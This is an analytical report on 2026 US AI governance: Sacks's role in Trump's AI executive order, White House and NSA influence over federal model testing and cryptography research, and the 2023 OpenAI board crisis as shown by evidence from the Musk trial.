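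Aghion and Tirole distinguish between deciding and changing the outcome. The decision was Trump's, and if he disliked regulation as much as Axios's source believed, Sacks was pushing him towards something he already wanted. But Trump's staff had invited the guests and expected him to sign, so he would most likely have signed that afternoon if Sacks had kept quiet. His dislike of regulation is probably why one adviser's objections were enough to stop him.

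### What changed by June

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces the text, so readers can compare the two versions clause by clause.

| Clause | May draft | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1: purpose | Promote AI and security by working with industry | Same |
| Section 2: government defences | Deadlines of 30 or 60 days to protect federal systems, share information about software flaws and expand hiring | Same |
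| Section 3: officials involved | Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency lead. They consult White House officials and the head of the federal standards institute. | Same, except that they consult the commerce secretary, through the head of the institute |
| Section 3(a): models covered | The NSA's director decides, with the help of a classified test of hacking ability | Same |
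| Section 3(b): early access | Voluntary, for up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before that release |
| Section 3(b): trusted partners | Companies and the government choose them together | Same |
| Section 3(c): licensing | The section authorises no compulsory licence or permit for new models | Same, word for word |
| Section 4: crime | The attorney general gives priority to prosecuting AI-assisted hacking | Same |
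| Section 5: general provisions | The order gives nobody a right to sue the government | Same |

Apart from small wording edits, only two things changed. The new consultation list put the commerce secretary, who oversees the standards institute, above the institute's director in the process. The more important change cut the government's maximum head start from 90 days to 30.

A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with more than this, saying that he had kept the system voluntary and confined it to advanced models, and that he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had pushed for the language against licensing. But all three features were already in the May draft, so they cannot have resulted from a call he made after it was written. Sacks may have helped put them there during the earlier negotiations.

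Sacks also claimed a success that does not appear in the order's text. According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he wrote on 2 June that participants had agreed to apply the order only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to small updates. The order leaves the threshold to the NSA's director. An understanding reached in conversation may guide the director but is not binding.

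Sacks's responsibility for the shorter window is harder to establish. He had asked for one at his briefing, and industry officials had also pressed for it, but the draft still allowed 90 days when the White House sent out its invitations. After the cancellation, officials accepted 30. This suggests that the calls helped persuade them, though Trump also wanted to be sure the industry supported the order. Sacks called the shorter window a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying new models. He had reason to exaggerate his success, and the practical effect depends on the companies, which may give the government less than 30 days or nothing at all.

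*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, includes an assessment by Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance. He wrote that Sacks perhaps "won the battle" over the delay but "lost the war" because Trump signed practically the same document. This is mostly right. The calls probably delayed the order by 12 days and helped to shorten the window, but the system for reviewing models remained.

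Other officials limited what Sacks could achieve. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, revived the order with help from Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several large AI companies also told the administration that it could not put off the matter forever. Sacks joined the decisive meeting on 1 June by phone, and Trump approved the order that night.

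Sacks's influence on daily decisions then shrank. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that he had stepped back from day-to-day work by mid-June. It also described new export controls on Anthropic as "effectively creating a licensing regime", which Sacks had warned against. In September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him a top Trump adviser on AI. The next month Trump gave the title of AI czar to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*).

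### The case for advisers like Sacks

Governments need people who understand AI, and many of those people have made their money from it. As an example of officials who lack that understanding, Shontell cited a 2018 Senate hearing where 84-year-old senator Orrin Hatch asked Zuckerberg how Facebook made money. Sacks told her that Washington had too many "Think Tank intellectuals" with little experience of technology. A strict ban on conflicts of interest would keep out many people with that experience, or require them to sell their holdings for a job that lasts a few months.

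Some of his objections to the draft were also reasonable. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, conceded that a 90-day wait was a real drawback and that the government's testing centre might not have the staff to review every model. They cited a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. An adviser who can reach the president at once may prevent a mistake that a slower process would have missed. By this argument, Sacks helped to secure a better rule, the 30-day window.

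But his expertise does not explain why he needed to intervene on the last morning, since he had already seen the order and discussed it with the officials in charge. He called Trump without telling them, so they had no chance to answer him before the president heard his case. He also did not speak for everyone who understood the technology. Anthropic and OpenAI, which build some of the models the order would have covered, both favoured the voluntary system, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

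The strongest defence of Sacks's role is that Trump, whom voters elected, kept control of the decisions. He could take or refuse Sacks's advice, and in June he approved a system that Sacks had opposed two weeks earlier.

Voters, however, have little power over such an arrangement. The Constitution bars Trump from being elected again, so they cannot punish him at the next election for relying on the wrong adviser. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release. The public learned of Sacks's call only because officials were angry enough to tell reporters. Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that stable AI policy would have to come from Congress. An adviser could still lobby the president against such a law, but the president could not cancel it by himself.

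## White House and intelligence officials as gatekeepers of AI testing

Trump's June order invited AI companies to show the government their most capable models early. A small unit of the Commerce Department does part of the work of testing those models and telling officials what they can do. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). By mid-October the unit had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

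### What the centre can and cannot do

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It evaluates the safety and abilities of advanced models and takes part in the administration's system for testing them before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). If its staff found that a new model could break into hospital networks without human help, the company might delay the release, add safeguards or offer the model only to security firms. An official who could choose which models CAISI examined, tone down its findings or keep them private would therefore have some influence over releases, even without the authority to forbid them.

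The centre's budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story. The story contrasts AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards. During Joe Biden's presidency, AI companies began sharing details of their models with the centre under voluntary agreements, so a company that disliked a finding might not offer its next model.

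The National Security Agency (NSA), the main US eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, also tests AI models, and the June order lets its director decide which models the order covers. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to probe the top models for dangerous abilities. An official who controlled CAISSI would therefore control only part of federal testing, and perhaps not the most important part.

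### Changes at the centre in 2026

| When | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| April | The administration hires Collin Burns as director and dismisses him within days | AP reports the dismissal as fact; anonymous sources give the reason |
| April | Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, becomes director | Several news organisations |
| About April | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invites two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre | One senior Commerce Department official |
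| July | Fall resigns | The centre confirms it |
| By August | The centre stops publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress starts asking why | AP reports both as fact |
| 12 October | News breaks of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross | One White House official |
| 8 November | AP reports that someone recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office | Two anonymous former government officials |

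Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, cites the Washington Post's sources as saying this was why officials pushed him out. His past job could also have raised an ordinary conflict of interest, since he would have overseen tests of his former employer's models. Fall left after about three months, and Collins (2026) found no public explanation for his departure in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. He was still doing both jobs in November.

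The evidence that the White House wanted more control over the centre is reasonably good, though each claim rests on only one or two people. The Commerce official and the White House official both spoke to the news site The Information, and Reuters relayed their accounts. They agreed on the direction of the change but differed somewhat on the reason, each giving a version that favoured their own side. The Commerce official described an invitation from Lutnick, while the White House official blamed problems in coordinating with Lutnick's department.

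It is less clear whether the three officials ever moved. AP's two sources described a request to report informally, which is looser than a transfer. Both sources had already left the government, though AP said they knew about the continuing conversations.

No one has publicly identified a test result that changed because of any of this. Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, because the centre no longer publishes its reports. If an official softened a finding, outsiders would have no published version to compare with an earlier draft, and a company that benefited would have no reason to complain.

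### Which jobs the Senate votes on

Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had no AI title, but she revived the June order after Trump cancelled its signing. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that would coordinate federal work on AI and answer to him and Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead ...* (2026). Wiles could therefore hear from every agency on the task force and help decide which disagreements reached the president. Her influence came with her White House position, and on 6 November Trump announced that she would leave that position for a different role, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*.

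Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force. He oversees 18 intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and took on AI czar as a second title. The group also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The heads of the government's personnel office and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, are also members, as is the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

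Most of these people hold posts that require Senate confirmation, but the Senate did not vote separately on the AI work that Trump or Lutnick gave them.

| Official | Main post | Does the Senate vote on the post? | Work on AI added without a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Yes | AI czar and leader of the Super Intelligence Force |
| Michael Kratsios | Director of the White House science office | Yes | Co-managing CAISSI, by Lutnick's reported invitation |
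| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | Yes | Co-managing CAISSI, by the same invitation |
| Arvind Raman | Director of NIST | Yes | Acting director of CAISSI |
| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff, until her reassignment | No | Supervising the task force alongside Trump |

Senators questioned Clayton on 15 July, less than three months before he became AI czar. He told them that AI was "not only an opportunity but a threat", as Lotz and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump expected to tap DNI Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. The Senate later confirmed him to run the intelligence agencies, without any Democratic votes. It had not considered whether he should also coordinate policy on consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, all of whom the task force is meant to consult.

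Senate confirmation still matters after an official takes on extra work. Congress can call the intelligence director to testify, whereas presidents of both parties have often refused to let their White House staff do so. This difference complicates the criticism of the CAISSI plan. CAISSI's three senior officials would have moved into the White House, but they would have reported to two Senate-confirmed officials. A senator could at least have asked Kratsios in a hearing whether he had changed a test result.

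### Testing behind closed doors

The June order publicly set out a voluntary system, but much of what followed has been private. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that a new process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, and that many of its details were confidential. CAISI's place in these arrangements is uncertain. Сизов noted that when the White House launched "Gold Eagle", a programme for sharing information about security flaws, in July, it did not list the centre among the participating federal bodies.

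In December, VandeHei wrote that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delayed their release, "like a secret regulatory regime". He also wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". If so, a system that Trump's order described as voluntary sometimes worked like a licensing system, which the order said it did not authorise.

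This is the most serious claim about government testing, but there is little evidence for it. VandeHei named no models and did not say how many people had told him. "Pulled back" may also refer partly to events that were already public. In June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that in effect forced Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models off the market, according to Сизов. The department lifted the restrictions by the end of the month, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans. Those two models could be among VandeHei's "several", but their withdrawal was public, so it would not account for a secret rejection.

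### The NSA's request to stop cryptography research

The best-documented case of an intelligence agency influencing AI companies in this period concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISSI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on this mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

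The first sign of a pause came when Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. On 3 December The New York Times attributed the pauses to the NSA, citing sources who said the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop and to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

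Reuters then reported, citing two people, that Google had also paused. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carried the Reuters story, Google's work had almost stopped in November. One of the two people said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei agreed that the administration had asked for a pause but wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

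On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when" (Anthropic, 2026). They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. But the statement did not mention a request from the NSA or a pause.

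Omitting the request does not amount to denying it, since the companies had just said that they were consulting officials about what to reveal, and the officials may have preferred to leave it out. Parts of the statement even read like an objection to a pause. The companies defended testing their models' ability to break codes, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

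Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closer to acknowledging the government's role. According to Geo News, he said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it should determine how such work happens, who sees it and when.

Together, these accounts make it likely that the NSA asked for a pause and that its request changed what at least some companies did. This is much stronger evidence of influence than anyone has produced about CAISSI's findings. The companies might have slowed down anyway to protect dangerous results. But Reuters' sources described frustration among the researchers, and one complained that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, which suggests some staff would have carried on.

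The NSA was also considering longer-lasting restrictions. Its proposals, which it had shared with the companies, would require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what customers could do with commercial models, and let the agency see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. The Commerce Department had historically been responsible for guarding against the spread of American cryptography.

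### Why companies may obey a request

A company can legally refuse a request, but it may expect the refusal to hurt its other dealings with the government, which also buys AI models, grants export licences and decides how long to examine new releases. Anthropic had seen in June how quickly the Commerce Department could remove its models from the market. If the NSA approached it a few months later, the company's managers would have remembered that episode without any official mentioning it. None of the published accounts describes a threat, but the request could have worked without one.

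Companies may also comply because they cannot check the NSA's reasons. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a person with the right to decide often approves a better-informed person's proposal. The companies had the right to run their own research, but the NSA knew more about which secret systems relied on the weak mathematics and what foreign spies might already have. The companies knew more about what their models had found, but the proposed "first look" would reduce that advantage because the NSA would no longer depend on them to decide which results to report.

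Asking several rivals to pause at once makes it easier for each to comply. A company that pauses alone may lose its lead, but if its main American competitors pause too, it mostly has to worry about foreign ones. Chinese companies were therefore the arrangement's obvious weakness. One of Reuters' sources pointed to estimates that China's models were only 90 days behind, so a two-month pause could use up most of the lead.

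Finally, the companies may have agreed with the NSA. Altman's comments are consistent with this, though he has good reason to sound agreeable because his company depends on the government's goodwill.

A legal order would normally have to identify the law behind it, and a company could challenge it in court. When officials make a private request instead, there is no order for a judge to review or the public to read. The request may also have no end date. Hoover's FBI kept using old permissions that each new attorney general had failed to examine, and an open-ended understanding between an agency and three companies could last in much the same way.

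### When secrecy is justified

There was a good reason to keep some of this secret. If a company publishes a method for breaking a common form of encryption, criminals can use it before banks, hospitals and governments have replaced the affected systems. Even after speeding up their plans by several years, Anthropic and OpenAI, which found the flaws, planned to move their own systems to newer, unaffected encryption standards in the first half of 2027.

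Officials could even defend keeping the request itself secret for a while. If the NSA had announced in October that it wanted American companies to stop this research, foreign laboratories would have learned that there was something worth looking for.

That argument became much weaker on 2 December, when the NSA and other agencies publicly announced the discoveries. After that, officials could have confirmed the pause, named the legal basis for any new rules and said when the restrictions would end, without describing any of the weaknesses. The intelligence committees in Congress can also hear sensitive matters in private, so officials can keep a request from the public and still disclose it to people who could object.

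Secrecy also made the government's warnings hard to assess. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), published in a small newsletter called The Rupture Brief, compared two notices from 2 December. In one, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both may be true, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but outsiders could not judge without knowing which algorithms were weak.

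The NSA is also an awkward body to entrust with such secrets, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. If it learns of a new weakness first, it could use it to spy on foreign governments before anyone repairs it. No published evidence suggests that the NSA did so here, and it urged people in its warning to replace the weak systems. Still, someone who does not benefit from the secrecy should help decide how long to keep a flaw secret.

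Critics doubted that the secrecy would last. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". In the 1990s the US government tried and failed to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs. A clearance rule might also leave some of the companies' many foreign researchers unable to read their own work once the government classified it.

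AI safety testing requires less secrecy than code-breaking. CAISI would have good reason to withhold step-by-step instructions for an attack devised by a model, but it could still publish a summary of how dangerous the model was, and it published reports until 2026. Ending those reports therefore needs a more specific justification than national security in general, and none was public by November. Private evaluators also test some models, but they depend on the companies for access.

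### Political pressure or clearer responsibility?

White House control of AI testing could bias findings toward what the president wants to hear. Trump prefers light regulation and has called fears that AI threatens humanity a hoax, according to Lotz and Curi. Staff who report to his office might hesitate to write that a popular American model was dangerous, even if nobody told them to hold back. Burns's dismissal would make them more cautious if they believed the reported reason for it. Staff could also feel pressure to produce a harsh finding about a model if the administration were in a dispute with the company that made it. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would do this work.

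Independent expert testing has weaknesses too. Voters cannot remove the director of a testing centre, and companies and larger agencies can easily ignore a centre with $10 million and no permanent leader. In AP's account, defenders of the move argued that closeness to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House official who spoke to The Information wanted CAISI's leaders nearer to the people making decisions about AI. If the president's own staff ran the tests and a dangerous model still passed, he would find it harder to blame a unit deep inside the Commerce Department.

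A third option would be to give independent experts real powers. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former antitrust official, called for an expert federal agency with enforceable rules in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026). They were mainly concerned about companies that answer only to themselves and their shareholders. But such an agency, which Congress would have to create, could also resist a White House that wanted a softer report if the president could not dismiss its leaders at will.

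The argument for responsibility is good in principle but fits the reported arrangement badly. A president takes responsibility for testing by announcing that his staff run it, naming the person in charge and defending the results. An informal reporting line gives his staff influence over testing while Commerce officials remain formally responsible, so each side can blame the other for a bad decision. There was also no sign of the extra money that some defenders of the move thought possible. In November AP still put the centre's budget at $10 million.

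## OpenAI in 2023: a funder without a board seat and a board that was overruled

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, had no vote on the board. The employees had no vote either, but almost all of them threatened to resign.

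The accounts of Sacks and the federal testing centre depend heavily on anonymous sources. The evidence on OpenAI includes texts, emails and sworn testimony, because co-founder Elon Musk sued the company and the case went to trial in 2026.

### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, with a cap on investors' returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026).

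Investors bought a claim on profits, but the nonprofit's board kept legal control of the whole group. The directors chose new members themselves, and a majority could remove a fellow director by signing a document, without warning or a formal meeting.

Nine people sat on the board at the start of 2023, and three left during the year. The remaining six were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at a Georgetown University research centre. Four votes now made a majority, so Sutskever and the outsiders could dismiss Altman over his and Brockman's objections.

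This structure kept investors from taking control, but it also left the directors answerable to few people. Although a judge or a state attorney general could act against directors who broke the law, nobody could vote them out for a bad decision.

### From dismissal to return

Much of the case against Altman came from his senior colleagues. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, gave Sutskever screenshots and other documents, which he used in a 52-page memo to the three independent directors. Asked under oath why he had not sent it to the whole board, he said he had been having the discussions with the independent directors (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

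The directors had their own complaints. Toner testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that they also believed Altman had misled them about OpenAI's safety processes and his ownership of its startup fund.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 16 November | Four directors sign a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. |
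| Friday 17 November | The board tells Altman minutes before the dismissal and then announces that he was not "consistently candid". It also removes Brockman from the board, and he quits the company. Several senior researchers follow. |
| Saturday 18 November | The directors discuss bringing Altman back but reach no deal. |
| Sunday 19 November | Altman negotiates at OpenAI's offices, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The board instead appoints Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. |
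| Monday 20 November | Microsoft says it will hire Altman and Brockman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees sign a letter threatening to join them there unless the board resigns. Sutskever signs too. |
| Tuesday 21 November | Altman and Microsoft executives discuss possible directors by text. That night the two sides agree on his return and a new three-person board. |

Murati's position made the board's task much harder. She had supplied some of the evidence, but she told the directors that she would serve as interim chief executive only if they could "legitimize" their decision. Toner testified that Murati never told her own team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own choice could determine the outcome.

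### What Microsoft could do

OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers. "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," Sutskever told the court, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft could therefore have slowed OpenAI's work by delaying or withholding computing power, though there is no public evidence that it threatened to.

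This leverage depended on what the directors wanted OpenAI to be. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that commercial AI products needed a lot of computing power, but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A board prepared to run a much smaller research organisation could have resisted Microsoft for longer. Murati texted Altman that the directors did not care "if everyone quits", which suggests that at least some of them had considered this option.

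Microsoft also held a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it could keep selling products built on existing models even if OpenAI collapsed. Musk's lawyer questioned Nadella about his 2023 remark that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Nadella said he had been talking about the technology, and told the court, "We have agency." The licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board had the right to decide when it had built AGI, but that right was of little use to the board in a crisis over its chief executive.

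Microsoft's most important move was to offer jobs. The American Bazaar, citing Nadella's testimony, reported that within a day of the dismissal Microsoft was preparing to absorb OpenAI's leaders and much of its staff. Nadella then offered to hire every employee. He said he wanted to "hang on to the band" and keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival or joining Google or Musk. The offer protected Microsoft's investment and gave OpenAI's staff a place to go together, with computers ready for them.

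People inside OpenAI seem to have understood who had the power. Murati, whom the board had just put in charge, texted Altman that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this".

### The employees and the share sale

By the end of Monday, 745 of about 770 employees (97%) had signed the letter. Field puts the final number above 750. The signatories told the board that its handling of the dismissal had put their work and the company at risk.

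The employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let employees sell some of their shares. Altman's dismissal endangered the sale, which went ahead after he returned. An employee could have signed the letter out of loyalty, to protect a payout, or because everyone else on the team had signed. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The letter doesn't show which of these motives employees had or how many would really have left.

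The directors had to decide without knowing that. If even half the signatories had left, the directors would have been in charge of a much weaker company.

### Altman's relationships

Altman had no formal position at OpenAI that weekend, but he stayed in contact with Murati, its interim chief executive, and knew more about the board's deliberations than dismissed executives usually do. The two exchanged 78 texts over 14 hours between Sunday and Monday. He asked her whether things were going well or badly because "satya and others" were anxious, and she told him who his replacement would be. His texts also mention D'Angelo's attempts to get the board to accept a compromise.

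Altman also had help from outside the company. Thrive and other investors pressed for his return. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, helped plan his campaign, and that Chesky sent a journalist unflattering information about the board. Fortune (2023) reported that in December 2023 Toner accused OpenAI of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman.

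### Choosing the next directors

Nadella began asking for changes to OpenAI's governance during the crisis. He said "surprises are bad" but did not say whether Microsoft wanted a board seat (Jones (2023), in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

The next day Altman texted with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, about who should join the board. GeekWire published the names after lawyers introduced an unredacted copy of the messages at the trial. Scott gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their links to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board four months later.

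Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. When Altman proposed a board of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, Smith called Summers "too risky a proposition". Altman didn't much like the arrangement either, but he wanted to save the company and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night, and Summers got a seat.

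Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board was legally free to do so, but Altman asked whether Microsoft could live with the new board, so Microsoft's answer probably mattered to him. The texts show that Microsoft tried to influence who would oversee OpenAI and that Altman invited it to. They don't show that Microsoft imposed a director or that Greene would otherwise have joined. One evening of suggestions would also not meet British law's definition of a shadow director, an outsider whose instructions a board habitually follows.

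### Why the dismissal failed

The order of events suggests that pressure from Microsoft as an investor was not enough on its own to make the board give way. By Sunday the directors knew that their largest investor wanted Altman back, and they still appointed Shear. Then, on Monday, Microsoft's job offer became public and the staff threatened to accept it. But the board had been wavering earlier. Altman testified that the directors asked him to return the morning after they dismissed him, according to another Daily Journal report.

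The employees' threat did not decide the outcome by itself either. When Altman asked on Sunday night whether it was time to send the letter, Murati said it "wouldn't matter". By Monday morning she told Scott that they were close to having the board resign. When Scott asked, "For real this time?", she replied that Sutskever had signed the petition. Sutskever, who also publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal, was one of four remaining directors and the only one who worked at OpenAI. The other three still had a majority and could have refused to resign, but they had lost the one director who could defend the decision to the staff as a colleague.

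Few employees took the board's side, probably because it failed to explain itself. On Friday it gave no examples of what Altman had concealed. On Sunday it added that his lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company, again without examples. Nadella said he never got a specific explanation and called the handling of the dismissal "amateur city".

A fuller explanation from the board might have exposed Murati as a source or provoked a lawsuit. It might also have failed, since Toner gave several examples publicly in May 2024 and Altman kept his job. By then, though, a new board supported him, and employees no longer had to choose a side within days.

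The evidence suggests that the board's silence turned the staff against it and that Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave believable. Sutskever's change of mind then left three outsiders to defend the decision against nearly the whole company, and they gave way although they still had the votes to hold out. Microsoft's offer was probably the hardest of these factors to replace, because without it, hundreds of employees following a popular leader to a new company would have had to wait months for money and computers.

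The board's defeat differs from Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a subordinate gains real authority by knowing more than a superior. OpenAI's directors probably knew more than most employees about the complaints against Altman. They lost because the people who disagreed with them could leave and take much of the company's value with them.

The people who overruled the board have a reasonable defence. Four directors had removed the head of a major company at short notice, and no one above them could ask them to reconsider. Murati has said she acted quickly because she feared the dismissal would be disastrous, and in June 2026 she said OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't, as reported in iFeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). She had helped bring about the crisis, so she has an interest in this version, but people did resign. However, Microsoft and the staff would have had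 the same power to overrule the board if it had been right.

### What the outside review found

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024.

According to the summary, the old board's announcement accurately described its reasons. The board dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The directors did not expect the dismissal to destabilise the company, and they acted quickly, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm found that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

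That last phrase is narrow, because a board can have good reason to dismiss someone even when his conduct does not oblige it to. The summary has no finding on whether Altman had misled the directors, which was their central complaint. The deal that brought Altman back also created the body that commissioned the review, and that body used the findings to endorse him. Toner and McCauley were less satisfied, and said in a joint statement carried by Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024) that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

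### Elon Musk, an earlier funder

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years (Legum, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, 2026). He also sat on its board. When the founders discussed creating a for-profit company, he wanted control of it and the others refused (Michigan Public, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). DW reported Altman's testimony that Musk first suggested 90% of the shares and later asked for less, but always a majority. Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, but in 2025 the judge had noted evidence that Musk himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

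Trial exhibits covered by Lopatto (2026) include emails about a pause in Musk's quarterly donations. OpenAI has said that he withheld money during the negotiations and that another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries. If so, Musk tried much the same pressure that investors could apply in 2023, and it failed because OpenAI was small enough for someone else to pay the bills.

Musk left the board in February 2018. He cited a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was also developing AI, while OpenAI says he left because he could not get control. The two explanations are compatible, since the conflict of interest was real and the failed negotiations gave him less reason to tolerate it.

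Musk stayed connected to OpenAI through Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist who had advised the company since 2016 and sat on its board from 2020 to 2023. Around the time he left, she texted him to ask whether he wanted her to "stay close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing", according to The Washington Post. She testified that she sometimes told Musk and one of his aides what was happening at the company, Local News Matters (2026) reported. An email shows that Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, saw the terms of the planned for-profit company. He asked Zilis whether Altman had offered Musk a board seat or would offer him one.

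OpenAI portrayed Zilis as Musk's informant, but court records show that its founders also relied on her to pass their views to Musk. She told the court that they were "kind of bad at speaking together sometimes", according to Fortune (2026), which also reported that she and Musk lived together part of the time. Zilis denied neglecting her duties to OpenAI.

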